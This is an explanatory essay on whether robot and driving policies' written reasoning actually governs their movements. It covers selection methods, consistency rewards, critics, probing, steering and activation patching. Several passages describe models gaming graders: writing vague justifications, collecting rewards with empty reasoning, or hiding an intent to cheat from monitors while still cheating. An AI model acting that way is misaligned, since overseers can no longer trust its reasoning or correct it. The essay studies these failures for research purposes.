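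The translation may also omit something important. To check, researchers could collect sets of latent tokens that translate to nearly the same text and run the robot with each set in the same scene. If the translation is always "pick up the mug" but the arm grips the handle with some sets and the rim with others, the hidden plan determines the grip and the translation omits it.

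## Training and selecting actions to match the stated reasoning

Some developers try to fix mismatches between a robot's text and its movements by having the policy propose several movements and carry out one that fits the text. Others reward the policy during training when its text and movements agree. Both methods increase this agreement, but it is less clear whether they also give the text more influence over the movements.

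### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

SEAL, the method of Wu and colleagues, leaves the policy unchanged and works while the robot is running. After the policy writes its next step, such as "pick up the soup", SEAL goes through three stages:

1. **Propose.** The policy samples ten action sequences for that step. They differ because the policy draws each movement from a probability distribution.
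2. **Predict.** Parallel copies of the simulator play out the sequences until the policy is ready to write again.
3. **Check.** GPT-4o receives the first image of the episode, the predicted final image and the written step, and judges whether the result fulfils the step.

The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. In the soup and cream cheese example, GPT-4o should reject any sequence that ends with the cream cheese in the gripper.

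Wu and colleagues ran 50 simulated trials per task. On familiar LIBERO tasks, SEAL succeeded 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the training data. Success stayed above 91% when they reworded the instructions or described the objects differently. It fell to 45% with a new background and camera position, still more than 17 points ahead of the next-best method. They also tested new combinations of learned tasks, such as putting into a basket two objects that had never gone there together in training. Increasing the number of candidates from one to ten raised success on these combinations by 15%.

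The gains fit the finding that the written plans were right on familiar tasks and that most failures came from the movements. If the plan is right and at least one of the ten sequences carries it out, a good checker will find that sequence. But SEAL will also select movements that carry out a wrong plan, so it would suit DeepThinkVLA poorly, since Claude Opus 5 judged more than 40% of that policy's sampled traces wrong.

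The results probably overstate how much SEAL would help a real robot. Its predictions come from copies of the same simulator that runs the test, so they are almost perfect. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. GPT-4o also misjudges fine contact between the gripper and an object, and scenes where one object hides another.

V-GPS, an earlier selection method, also chooses among ten candidates, but it scores each one with a learned estimate of its value instead of simulating the outcome. SEAL's lead over V-GPS may therefore come as much from simulating outcomes as from checking them against the plan. Researchers could separate the two effects by having GPT-4o judge the simulated outcomes against the user's instruction alone.

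### Whether selection makes the text a cause

Selection can make text affect a robot's actions even if the policy ignores that text. Suppose that, in a certain scene, each sequence such a policy proposes has a 70% chance of taking the soup, a 20% chance of taking the cream cheese and a 10% chance of taking the butter. Without selection, the arm takes the butter 10% of the time whether the text says "soup" or "butter".

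Now add ten candidates and a perfect checker. If the text is "pick up the butter", the chance that at least one candidate takes the butter is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 0.65.

The arm will take the butter about 65% of the time. If the text is "pick up the soup", the arm will almost never take the butter, because at least one candidate nearly always takes the soup. The edit now changes how often the arm takes the butter by about 65 percentage points, entirely through the checker.

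This influence is limited to movements that the policy already proposes. If only one sequence in a thousand takes the butter, there is about a 1% chance that any of ten candidates will. The checker also judges only the result of the step. If the policy writes "pick up the soup because it is nearest", SEAL makes the arm more likely to pick up the soup, but doesn't test whether distance affected the choice.

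An engineer can therefore say with some confidence that a robot running SEAL carried out a sequence because its predicted result matched the written step. This explains the selection, but not why the policy wrote the step or why several of its proposals would have led to other results. Selection can also hide how often the policy departs from its own plan, because a log that contains only the chosen sequence will show close agreement whether the first candidate passed or only the tenth did. Keeping the rejected candidates in the log would make these departures visible.

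### Rewarding consistency in Alpamayo

Running SEAL takes extra time and computation at every step, so some developers try to improve the agreement between reasoning and action during training. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its first driving model of this kind, describes reinforcement learning with three rewards, for the quality of the reasoning, the quality of the path, and the consistency between the two.

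A large reasoning model grades the quality of the reasoning text. Foutter and colleagues reproduce the grading prompt, which tells the model to score from 0 to 5 how well the text matches a reference in both behaviour and causes. To stop the human annotators who write these references from citing events that hadn't happened yet, NVIDIA has them first list possible causes from the two seconds before a decision, and only then explain what the car did. Their explanations are still an outsider's account of a driver's reasons.

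The consistency reward compares the text with the path the model itself produces. Foutter and colleagues describe this kind of reward as a heuristic check. A simple version would classify the path with a label such as "slowing" or "steering left" and test whether the text calls for the same action.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved reasoning quality by 45% and consistency by 37%. A large reasoning model provided both the reward and the measurement for reasoning quality, so the 45% may partly reflect text that such graders score highly. The gain in consistency may have come from the paths moving towards the text, the text moving towards the paths, or both becoming more accurate and so agreeing more often.

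The design allows any of these, because the component that draws the path can bypass the text. The consistency learned in training may also not carry over to use. NVIDIA trains the language model to write each path as 128 tokens, partly because this makes reinforcement learning easier, but in use the separate action component draws the path instead.

Alpamayo 1.5 had more training with this kind of reward than R1, and it also responds more strongly to changes in the meaning of its text. This is the best sign that such rewards can increase the text's influence on actions as well as its agreement with them.

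Some robot-arm developers reward the reasoning only through the movement that follows it. *RoboAlign* (2026) averages a score for using the right format and a score for how closely the action tokens match the recorded ones. Like the reward for DeepThinkVLA, this average can be high even when the text did not influence the movement.

### Keeping the reasoning that predicts the action

Developers can also select the reasoning itself before a policy learns from it. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced R&B-EnCoRe, which favours reasoning that helps a model predict the recorded action.

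For robot arms, they start with the kinds of lines used in embodied chain-of-thought and leave some out at random. One model then learns two jobs from these traces. In one job, it receives the scene and task *c* and writes reasoning *z* followed by an action *a*. In the other, it receives the correct action as well and writes reasoning to go with it. The second job produces several candidate traces for each recorded action, and each candidate gets a weight:

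weight = p(*z*, *a* | *c*) / q(*z* | *c*, *a*) = p(*a* | *c*, *z*) × p(*z* | *c*) / q(*z* | *c*, *a*)

Here p is the model's probability when it doesn't know the action in advance, and q is its probability when it does. The factor p(*a* | *c*, *z*) is high if the reasoning makes the correct action likely. The rest of the expression is low if the reasoning is easy to write only in hindsight. The method picks one candidate trace at random, favoring those with higher weights, and trains a new policy on the selected traces.

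Suppose the recorded arm moved left and there are two candidates, with these invented probabilities:

| Candidate | p(*a* \| *c*, *z*) | p(*z* \| *c*) | q(*z* \| *c*, *a*) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Move left" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| A list of every object | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The method would choose "move left" 71% of the time (0.25 out of 0.35). The text accompanying "move left" is twice as likely in hindsight, which counts against that choice, but the text makes the action five times as likely.

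On LIBERO-90, the resulting policy succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a policy trained on every line and 75.9% for one trained without reasoning. It also wrote about half as much text as the policy trained on every line. The method mostly kept lines that describe movements, gripper positions and subtasks, rather than lines that explain a subtask or a movement. This matches the ERVLA study, where stated reasons did little to improve a robot's success.

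The gain was larger on a real arm. The policy trained on selected reasoning completed 94 of 117 attempts, against 74 for the policy trained on every line and 62 for the one without reasoning. But Ganai and colleagues kept the policy from writing out its reasoning in these trials so that the arm would respond faster. The text therefore couldn't have caused the movements. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, learning to write the reasoning evidently improved the policy.

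In a separate test with the text switched on, the selected reasoning also worked better than the full version in cluttered scenes with unfamiliar objects. It cut the time per step from more than five seconds to about three. Objects often slipped out of the gripper with the longer delay.

The selection removes only some of the useless reasoning. For walking and wheeled robots, Ganai and colleagues included a deliberately useless line, a subjective description of the weather, in each trace with a 50% chance. After selection, it still appeared in about 37% of traces.

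Reasoning that predicts an action doesn't necessarily explain it. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning *functional* if it improves a policy's performance, and distinguish this from faithful reasoning. Text such as "move left" predicts the action very well because a program computed the text from the movement. A method that rewards prediction will therefore tend to favour text that restates a movement over text that gives a reason for it.

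### Pinocchio and its five checks

Foutter and colleagues first asked whether a model that drives better after reinforcement learning also reasons better. For 200 samples, an annotator compared the text an Alpamayo model produced before and after this training, and judged whether the text had changed and whether it fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version of the model planned the more accurate path.

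Improvements in the text and in the path were only loosely related. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the text had improved, but the trained version often planned better paths even where its text was unchanged, wrong in both versions or worse. The study relied on one person's judgements and split 200 samples into several groups, so it can't establish much about any one group. It suggests that a better path is poor evidence of better reasoning.

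They then trained Pinocchio, their critic, to check the five pairs in their consistency test: image and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. The 40,000 training examples included existing annotations, the driving policy's own output, traces with one part swapped for the same part of another trace, and traces in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had introduced a subtle contradiction. Gemini then labelled each pair as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 traces, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair.

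The labelling differs from the second check as stated. Gemini is prompted to compare the justification with the camera image and to ignore the written description. A justification that fits the image can therefore pass even if it does not follow from the description.

Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on examples it hadn't seen. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent examples, so a critic that approved everything would score 50%. It did best at judging whether the decision follows from the justification (94%) and worst at judging whether the justification fits the scene (78%). Gemini supplied the labels, so these figures measure how well Pinocchio reproduces them.

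The researchers used the critic to train a driving policy with

reward = −(path error in metres) + Σ log P(consistent) + format score,

where the sum runs over the five checks. The logarithm makes one clear failure expensive. If the critic gives all five checks a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.5. If one of them drops to 0.01, the sum is −5.0. That costs the policy as much as planning a path 4.5 metres further from the human driver's.

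For comparison, they trained the same starting policy with four other rewards. The first was path error alone, and the second was a general-purpose model's score for the text and path against a reference. The other two were meant to make the path depend on the text. One rewarded text that made the policy's own path more likely than it would be with no text. The other rewarded the policy if its path was more likely after its own text than after text for a different manoeuvre.

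All the training scenes came from the United States, and the main test used about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Gemini judged the consistency.

| Reward | Path error | Passed all five checks | Description fits the image | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.117 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Path error | 4.169 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Judge's score | 4.282 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
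| Path more likely with the text than without | 5.546 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| Path more likely with its own text than with other text | 4.196 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the highest overall consistency, but its path error was about 16 centimetres higher than with the reward for path error alone. The judge's reward did better on the match between description and image, which is also one of the checks that are hard for Pinocchio. On about 15,000 American scenes, Pinocchio's lead over the judge's reward was smaller, at 64.8% to 62.4%.

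These small leads are hard to interpret because Gemini generated the reasoning that the policy first learned to imitate, labelled the critic's training data and scored the final test. A policy trained with Pinocchio may have become more consistent, or it may have learned to produce outputs that Gemini tends to accept. Human ratings of the final policies would help distinguish these two explanations.

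Consistency rose by almost 16 points with the reward for path error alone. A more accurate path presumably matches sensible text more often, so agreement can improve without being rewarded directly.

Of the two rewards for dependence on the text, the one that compared the policy's own text with other text raised consistency from 27.7% to 43.9%, about as much as the reward for path error alone. The one that compared the policy's text with no text lowered consistency slightly, to 25.0%. These scores measure only agreement, so they do not show whether the text gained influence. To compare the text's influence across the six policies, the researchers would have to edit the text and measure how the paths change.

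The test on the 66 scenes with painted-in hazards comes closer to testing causes. Gemini compared each policy's responses with and without the hazard. The policy trained with Pinocchio got both the words and the path right in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with one response per scene, the difference is between about five successes and three, which could easily be chance. Policies trained from the same starting point with the path-error reward or the judge's reward also had three successes each.

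The separate scores for words and path are more informative. The Pinocchio-trained policy changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes, but its text clearly identified the hazard and called for a reaction in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the policy changed its path appropriately without properly identifying the hazard in its text. Only the image had changed, so this looks like a bypass, even though the policy was trained for consistency.

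### Text that learns to agree

Training can increase a reward for agreement between text and movement by changing either one. Suppose a car brakes for the vehicle in front while its text gives a pedestrian as the reason. Training could make the car respond to the pedestrian. It could also teach the model to predict its own braking from the image and write "slow down" with whatever reason the grader accepts. The second change would raise the reward just as much, but the text would still have no effect on the braking.

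Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a trace can be fully consistent even when the model bypasses it. Rewarding consistency adds to the problem, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including outputs that exploit weaknesses in the grader.

Pinocchio's labelling rules have one such weakness, because they require Gemini to mark a justification as consistent with the path if it is vague and makes no specific claim about motion. "The car should proceed carefully" would pass with almost any path, while "the car should stop before the crossing" could fail. A policy could therefore raise its score by giving less specific justifications. Counting the specific claims in its justifications before and after training would show whether this happened.

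Such training can go wrong. In 2025 experiments with text-only models, researchers penalised models for writing that they intended to cheat on a task. Some models learned to leave the intention out of their reasoning and went on cheating, so the reasoning looked better to the grader but was less useful to anyone monitoring the model. Models can also exploit much simpler rewards. *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement* (2026) describes an image question-answering model that learned to collect rewards with empty reasoning sections, until its developers added a reward for the sections' content.

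*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI has responded to this risk by keeping automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning. Training on results alone may still change how a model reasons, but it doesn't directly reward the model for making its reasoning look good. The graders for NVIDIA's rewards and Pinocchio, by contrast, have to read the reasoning.

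### Checking the text against physical motion

Robotics developers can reasonably reply to this objection that a grader can measure whether a car that planned to slow down did so, even though it can't directly observe whether a text-only model intended to cheat. If the text is "move left 4 cm", software can compare it with the arm's movement to within a few millimetres, so the wording alone can't pass the check.

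The reply is strongest if training can't change the text. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *From Reasoning to Action*, with a method called CoRAct. Their policy writes its intended movement as numbers and marks the point in the image that the gripper should reach. They first train the policy to write this text and act on it, then freeze both abilities. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the random numbers the action component starts from, which affect the movement it produces. The reward rises if the movement fits the text and if a predicted image of the outcome shows the gripper at the marked point. Training can't raise the reward by changing the text, so it has to change the movement.

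Agreement improved after this training. The text and the gripper command matched 91.8% of the time, up from 69.8%, and the average position error fell from 0.40 to 0.17 cm. The success rate rose from 47.5% to 51.8% on VLABench and from 73.5% to 75.5% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks.

These figures alone don't show that the text gained influence. During the reward stage, the text came from labels computed from the demonstrator's movement, so matching the text and copying the demonstrator were the same goal. A policy could have improved at both by using the image. In a more revealing test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol correct the movement text on two difficult tasks, and the policy acted on the correction.

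| Task | Training for agreement | Success with the policy's own text | Success with corrected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a flower | No | 24% | 52% |
| Insert a flower | Yes | 26% | 66% |
| Handle a chemistry tube | No | 22% | 40% |
| Handle a chemistry tube | Yes | 30% | 52% |

Correcting the movement text raised success by 18 to 40 points, which is good evidence that the text influences how this policy moves the arm. Correction helped even without the training for agreement. It helped more after that training, by 12 points on one task and four on the other, but with 50 trials per condition those differences could be due to chance.

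Measuring the robot's motion answers the objection for statements about motion. But if training can change the text, the policy could pass the same check by accurately predicting its own movement, without using the text to decide how to move. Such text would still be useful to a bystander who needs to know where the arm is going.

The check doesn't cover the stated reason. If a car outputs "slow down because of the cyclist", its speed can show that it slowed down but not that the cyclist was the reason. CoRAct avoids this problem because its text describes movements and positions without giving reasons. Zhang and colleagues leave subgoals and longer plans for future work.

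To check the cyclist's role, developers would have to remove the cyclist from the image and see whether the car still slows. They could also use such edited scenes to compute the reward, but the policy might then learn to respond to the particular edits it was trained on. To guard against this, they could keep some kinds of edits out of training and test the policy on those.

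## Evidence from inside the policy

Each layer of a policy turns its input into lists of numbers, called the policy's *internal activity*, that lead to both the text it writes and the movements it makes. Researchers can read and change this activity, so they can look for the cause of a movement without relying on the reasons the policy states.

Researchers usually read a policy's internal activity by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the activity of one layer and predicts a fact, such as whether the gripper is holding a bowl. If the probe is right about new recordings, the layer contains that information, but the policy may not use it. A probe can't settle this because it leaves the policy's computation unchanged. Researchers therefore intervene with *feature steering*, in which they raise or lower one component of the activity while the policy runs and see whether the movement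 changes.

### Reading object and action states

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded OpenVLA's activations while it put bowls on plates in LIBERO-Spatial. On each of 33 sets of activations, they trained one probe to detect object states ("the bowl is on the plate") and another to detect action states ("the bowl is grasped"). Both kinds of probe were more than 90% accurate in most layers. The researchers had expected object states to appear in earlier layers than action states, but found no such order.

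These accuracies are less impressive than they look. Lu and colleagues kept every label that was true in 1% to 99% of frames, and a probe that always predicts "false" is 95% accurate on a label that is true in 5% of frames. Apart from the two bowls, the objects also start in the same places in all ten tasks, so a probe could predict many of the labels from the task and its current stage, without any information about individual objects.

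Information about the present scene also differs from information about what a movement will do. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that an ordinary probe on a version of OpenVLA read the current positions of mugs well, but accounted for only 64% and 62% of the variation in two mug heights after the next eight movements. A method that also estimated the change those movements would cause accounted for 95% and 96%.

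*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports the clearest case of information that can be read from a policy's activations but doesn't guide its actions. In each of five VLAs, a probe on the late layers was over 99% accurate at identifying the kind of prompt the policy had received. Yet when the prompt told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% when asked to do it.

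π0.5 did rely on its instruction when the scene left the goal open. With an empty prompt, its success fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal, but only from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO-Object. DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text also mattered most on LIBERO-Goal.

### Raising "slow" and "fast"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for components tied to ideas such as speed and height. They used the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

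output = Σ *a*ᵢ × **w**ᵢ

Each **w**ᵢ is a fixed list of numbers called a *value vector*, and *a*ᵢ is how strongly the current input activates it. A value vector has the same form as the model's final internal state, so software can convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One vector in π0-FAST gave high scores to "slow", "slowest" and "calm". Such patterns were about as common in π0 as in the vision-language model it was built from, even though π0's training rewarded only movements.

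The researchers steered a policy by choosing a group of value vectors with related words and fixing their activations at a constant, whatever the input.

The first test used OpenVLA on ten simulated LIBERO-Long tasks, with ten runs per task in each setting. The arm's hand moved 27.7% farther on average with "fast" vectors raised than with "slow" ones, and 148.5% farther in the most extreme setting. The standardised differences ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting the hand apparently moved no farther with "fast" vectors. In a separate test, "up" vectors from the later half of the network moved the hand 88% as far as "up" vectors chosen from all layers, while vectors from the earlier half moved it only 7% as far.

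The second robot was a real UR5 arm running π0-FAST. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, in which the arm carried the penguin low, high or in between. They fine-tuned another copy on 120 demonstrations of putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. The researchers then amplified six vectors for each concept and recorded ten runs per condition.

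The "low" vectors produced the lowest carrying height, and the "slow" vectors produced the smallest movements per step. Raising six random vectors had little effect, and adding the words to the instruction had less effect than steering. The "high" and "fast" vectors gave about the same results as no steering, perhaps because the model's normal movement was already high and fast.

The comparison with random vectors makes the "low" result good evidence that these components can influence the arm. The speed result is narrower because the researchers measured the slowdown only in the policy's predictions. To compare all versions on the same inputs, they had the arm carry out only the unsteered movements and recorded what the steered policy would have done.

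The name "slow" is also an interpretation. The researchers searched for both "slow" and "safe", and three of the six vectors they chose mainly give high scores to words about safety. Another gives high scores to several action tokens as well as to "slow", so raising it may have directly made particular movements more likely. Even if the label were perfect, the test would only partly check a stated reason. If a robot writes "I will move slowly because the cup is full", steering "slow" can test whether those vectors affect speed, but not whether the full cup activated them.

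### Splitting activity into features

A single number in a layer usually contributes to many quantities at once, which makes it hard to label. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, it learns a larger set of directions than the layer has numbers, and describes each moment using only a few of them:

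activity ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ × **d**ⱼ, with nearly every *f*ⱼ equal to zero.

Each direction **d**ⱼ is a *feature*, and *f*ⱼ is its strength. Researchers can steer a feature by fixing its strength at a high value.

The method finds features but doesn't label them. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), people examined a sample of features by hand, and a classifier trained on their judgements sorted the rest. A feature that someone labels "grasping the mug" might instead respond to closed fingers or to the place where the mug usually stood. Grant and colleagues argue that steering one feature can't separate an object from its usual location, because the two occur together in the training data.

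Training more than 520 sparse autoencoders on the five VLAs yielded 79 identified concepts. Depending on the policy, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations tested, probably because several features carry the same concept. An engineer who removes a "mug" feature and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the mug was irrelevant.

The replacement itself can also break the policy. One type of autoencoder reproduced over 95% of the variation in π0.5's activity after averaging it across the planned movements. When Grant and colleagues fed this reconstruction back into the policy, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing.

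A drop in success is weak evidence about what a feature means, because almost any damage to the policy could cause one. According to Grant and colleagues, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that suppressing features linked to events in a task lowered the success of OpenVLA and π0.5. A specific change in behavior is more convincing. Grant and colleagues also describe work by Swann and colleagues, who steered features of π0.5 to change which object a real arm chose under an empty prompt.

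### Copying activity from another run

In *activation patching*, researchers record the policy's internal activity in one run, copy part of it into the same place in another run, and see how the robot's movement changes. The copied values come from real operation, so they are less artificial than a component fixed at an arbitrary strength, but the policy might never produce the resulting combination on its own.

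*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used patching to separate the choice of object from its location in π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. Suppose an arm is told to pick up an apple on its left, with a banana on its right. The researcher copies in activity from a run in which the fruits were swapped, so the banana was on the left, and the instruction named the banana. The arm should go right, to the banana, if that activity encodes "banana", but should still go left if it encodes "the place on the left".

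The study measured the shift along the path as

E = ⟨τ(patched) − τ(original), τ(reference) − τ(original)⟩ / ‖τ(reference) − τ(original)‖².

Here τ is the planned path, and the reference is the path the policy plans in the original scene when told to pick up the other object. A score of 0 means the patch did not move the planned path towards the reference, and 1 means it moved the path all the way to the reference.

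In the early and middle layers, activity at the noun in the instruction determined which object the arm selected, while activity in later layers carried the location. The action component took most of its information from a few adjacent layers. Patching the component's connection to a single layer gave a peak score of over 0.5 in MolmoBot, over 0.35 in π0.5 and nearly 0.3 in MolmoAct2.

These tests covered only the first moment of each episode. To check the result over whole tasks, the researchers trained a MolmoBot that kept only three of its 36 connections between the language model and the action component. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. A version that kept just one connection, from outside the important band, succeeded in 17.8%.

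Grant and colleagues copied much more activity at once. They recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task, then inserted it at every step while the policy worked on another task in another scene. In simulation, the movements resembled the recorded task more than the requested one 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties. On a real UR10e arm, the recorded task replaced the requested one in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size did this in 1 of 48 runs.

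The researchers then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 runs with the inserted activity, the arm went to the object's old position, sometimes closing on empty air. Without the inserted activity, it went to the new position. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores a movement tied to coordinates, not a representation of the object. This may overstate the case, because they had overwritten the last two of the action component's 18 layers at every position that encodes a movement, which is close to copying the movement itself.

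A more selective edit, which changed activity at the instruction's positions in the language model, restored the right goal in four of the five VLAs without any instruction. Random edits and edits from the wrong task did not restore it.

### Comparing internal activity with the written reason

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, compared internal activity with written reasoning for the same actions in Alpamayo 1.5 and InstructVLA, a robot-arm policy. They first had a separate language model predict, from Alpamayo's sentence alone, whether its planned path would stop within 6.4 seconds. The predictions were right for 84.3% of 1,181 clips, compared with 75.5% for always predicting that the car would keep going. In 36.9% of the clips, the same sentence also appeared elsewhere with the opposite outcome. One sentence about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead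 accompanied plans ranging from 10 to 208 metres of travel.

The researchers then found the direction in which a small change to the internal activity most affected the path, and two directions that affected the probability of the written sentence. The path direction overlapped with the text directions by an average of 1.9% in Alpamayo and 5.3% in InstructVLA. Low overlap is weak evidence by itself, because most pairs of directions overlap little in a space with thousands of dimensions. Random directions in Alpamayo overlap by about 1%.

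Steering the model's internal activity gave stronger evidence. With the sentence held fixed, a push along the path direction moved Alpamayo's path by up to 14 cm on average, even after any overlap with the text directions was removed. That was at least 44 times as far as an equally large push along a text direction moved it. Activity at the positions of the words can therefore affect the path without changing the words. Feng and colleagues also found that altered camera images could lead to a planned collision while the sentence did not change.

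Their text directions concern the probability of the whole sentence, so the experiment can't show whether an object named in that sentence influenced the path. A literature search found no study that changes a policy's internal representation of a named object and compares the effects on its text and its movement. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) provides a partial precedent in text-only models. It reports that probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a model would use a software tool, before the model had written any reasoning. Steering that early activity affected both the decision and the reasoning, which sometimes rationalised the change.

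A robot version could use a reasoning policy with soup and butter in view:

1. Record one run in which the instruction asks for soup and another in which it asks for butter. The policy should name the right object in its trace each time and reach for it.
2. Repeat the soup run, but copy in the butter run's activity at the noun in the instruction, before the policy writes anything.
3. Let the policy write and move, and record which object it names and which it takes.

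If the arm takes the butter after the patch while the text still names the soup, the text does not describe what directed the movement. If both switch to butter, the new text may have directed the arm, or the patch may have changed the text and the movement separately.

To tell these apart, researchers could patch the stored values that the action component reads at every layer, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes for Alpamayo. In an arm policy with this design, they could repeat the two swaps from the example of the pedestrian and the braking car. Copying in only the butter run's stored values for the inputs would show the effect through the bypass, and copying in only those for the reasoning would show the effect through the reasoning.

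The arm could switch after the second swap even if the word "butter" had no effect, because the values stored at each word also contain information from the image and the instruction. To test the word itself, the researchers would have to write "butter" into the trace of an otherwise unpatched soup run, let the model compute fresh values for it, and see whether the arm goes for the butter. They would also need random patches of the same size as a control.

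Finding the right activity to copy may be the hardest part. The layers that select an object in π0.5 may not do so in a policy that writes reasoning, and the existing studies cover few tasks. On real robot arms, Häon and colleagues tested two pick-and-place tasks, and Grant and colleagues swapped activity between only one pair of tasks. If a patch changed neither the text nor the movement, the researchers might have patched the wrong layer.

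## Using plans and explanations to trace a robot's error

After a failed run, a developer usually has a video, a log and perhaps a reasoning trace, and must decide which part of the system to repair. Reading the trace is the quickest way to form a guess, which the developer can test by replaying the moment of the error with the text of the trace corrected.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* describes a mistake by DeepThinkVLA, whose robot arm has to put a moka pot on the stove. The policy writes that it will now put the pot there, although the gripper is empty. The example below uses this mistake, but its sensor readings and replay counts are invented.

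### Working back from a failed run

The developer can work in five steps:

1. Find the moment when the run first went off course.
2. Compare the text with the image and the sensor readings, to look for an error of perception.
3. Compare the plan with the instruction, to look for an error of planning.
4. Compare the motion with the plan, to look for an error of execution.
5. Replay the same moment with corrected text and see whether the motion changes as intended.

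Nine seconds into the run, the robot's fingers closed beside the pot's handle. At ten seconds, the policy wrote that it was holding the pot, and at 14 seconds the video shows the arm carrying its empty hand to the stove. The robot therefore made two errors. It missed the handle, and it didn't detect the miss. A better grasp would have prevented the empty-handed trip to the stove, but the robot would still fail to detect its next missed grasp.

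*ProTracer* (2026) defines the start of a failure as the earliest moment at which a run is no longer on any path that could complete the task and then goes on to fail. To find that moment, the method uses readings from the robot's body to locate the boundaries between actions, turns further readings into text, and gives that text to a vision-language model along with the video.

The developer now checks the text written at ten seconds. The gripper's sensor measures the fingers as 0 mm apart, but the pot's handle would have held them about 15 mm apart, so the text is wrong about the scene. The mistake may not have affected the arm, because the part of the policy that produces the movement also receives the image.

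The plan fits the instruction. Placing the pot on the stove would be the right next step if the robot were holding the pot, so the developer has no reason to work on planning. If the policy had written "put the pot in the sink", the error would have been in the planning.

The motion fits the plan too, since the arm goes to the stove and opens its fingers there. The part that fails most often varies by system. Wu and colleagues traced most of SEAL's failures to the movements, while Ahn and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of SayCan's planning errors to the language model.

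For the replay, the developer restores the scene as it was at ten seconds and first runs the policy with its own text to check that the failure recurs. The developer then changes the text to say that the gripper is empty and that the arm should grasp the pot, and runs the policy again. If the arm now goes back for the pot, the text helped cause the movement. If it still heads for the stove, the developer has to look for another cause, such as a pattern learned in training of always lifting after the fingers close.

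"Grasp the pot" corrects a mistake, but it is also a new command, and a policy that obeys commands may follow it whatever caused the original error. The developer should therefore also test a third version of the text, which removes the false claim without replacing it. The table gives three possible results, as the number of replays out of 20 in which the arm goes back for the pot.

| Text in the replay | If the false text caused the failure | If something else did, but text can override it | If text has little influence |
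|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False claim removed | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Corrected | 17 | 17 | 2 |

A developer who tried only the corrected text couldn't tell the first two columns of results apart. The shortened text may be unlike anything the policy saw in training, though, so a poor result with it might come from the unnatural edit itself.

Even if the false text caused the failure, the developer still needs to find out why the policy wrote it. The most likely cause is the camera image, in which the hand may have hidden the gap between the fingers and the handle. The developer could test this by giving the policy a clearer view and checking whether it still writes that it is holding the pot. If the text becomes correct, perception is what needs fixing, even though the error reached the arm through the text.

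The Stanford researchers tried the replay on a similar mistake. DeepThinkVLA generated text saying that the arm was grasping the cream cheese and should place it in the bowl. The researchers replaced this with text saying that the arm was still approaching the cream cheese and had to pick it up, but the next ten movements hardly changed. A developer who got this result would do better to examine the part of the policy that produces the movements than to improve the policy's descriptions.

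One diagnosis is also little help in deciding which repair to make first. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) describes a method in which developers count failures by where they arise across a whole mobile robot system, use the counts to decide what to change, and then count again. Each repair changes the mix of failures. If better grasping gets more pots off the table, more runs will reach the stove and expose any failures there.

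### Asking the policy for the cause

Some developers skip the replay and prompt the policy for an explanation. *Breaking the Average* (2026) presents a method that holds the camera image fixed after a failure, prompts the VLA to explain its behaviour, and treats the explanation as the root cause. In its example, a robot fails to pick up a mug because it reaches from above. When the model is prompted to explain why it chose that grasp, its output describes top-down as "the statistically safest approach for cylindrical objects".

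The answer may be right, since a policy trained on many grasps from above could well favour them. But it is a post-hoc explanation, and a model could write the same sentence from general knowledge about mugs. The method also assumes that the policy has the correct physical knowledge but fails to use it when acting, and this assumption needs separate evidence.

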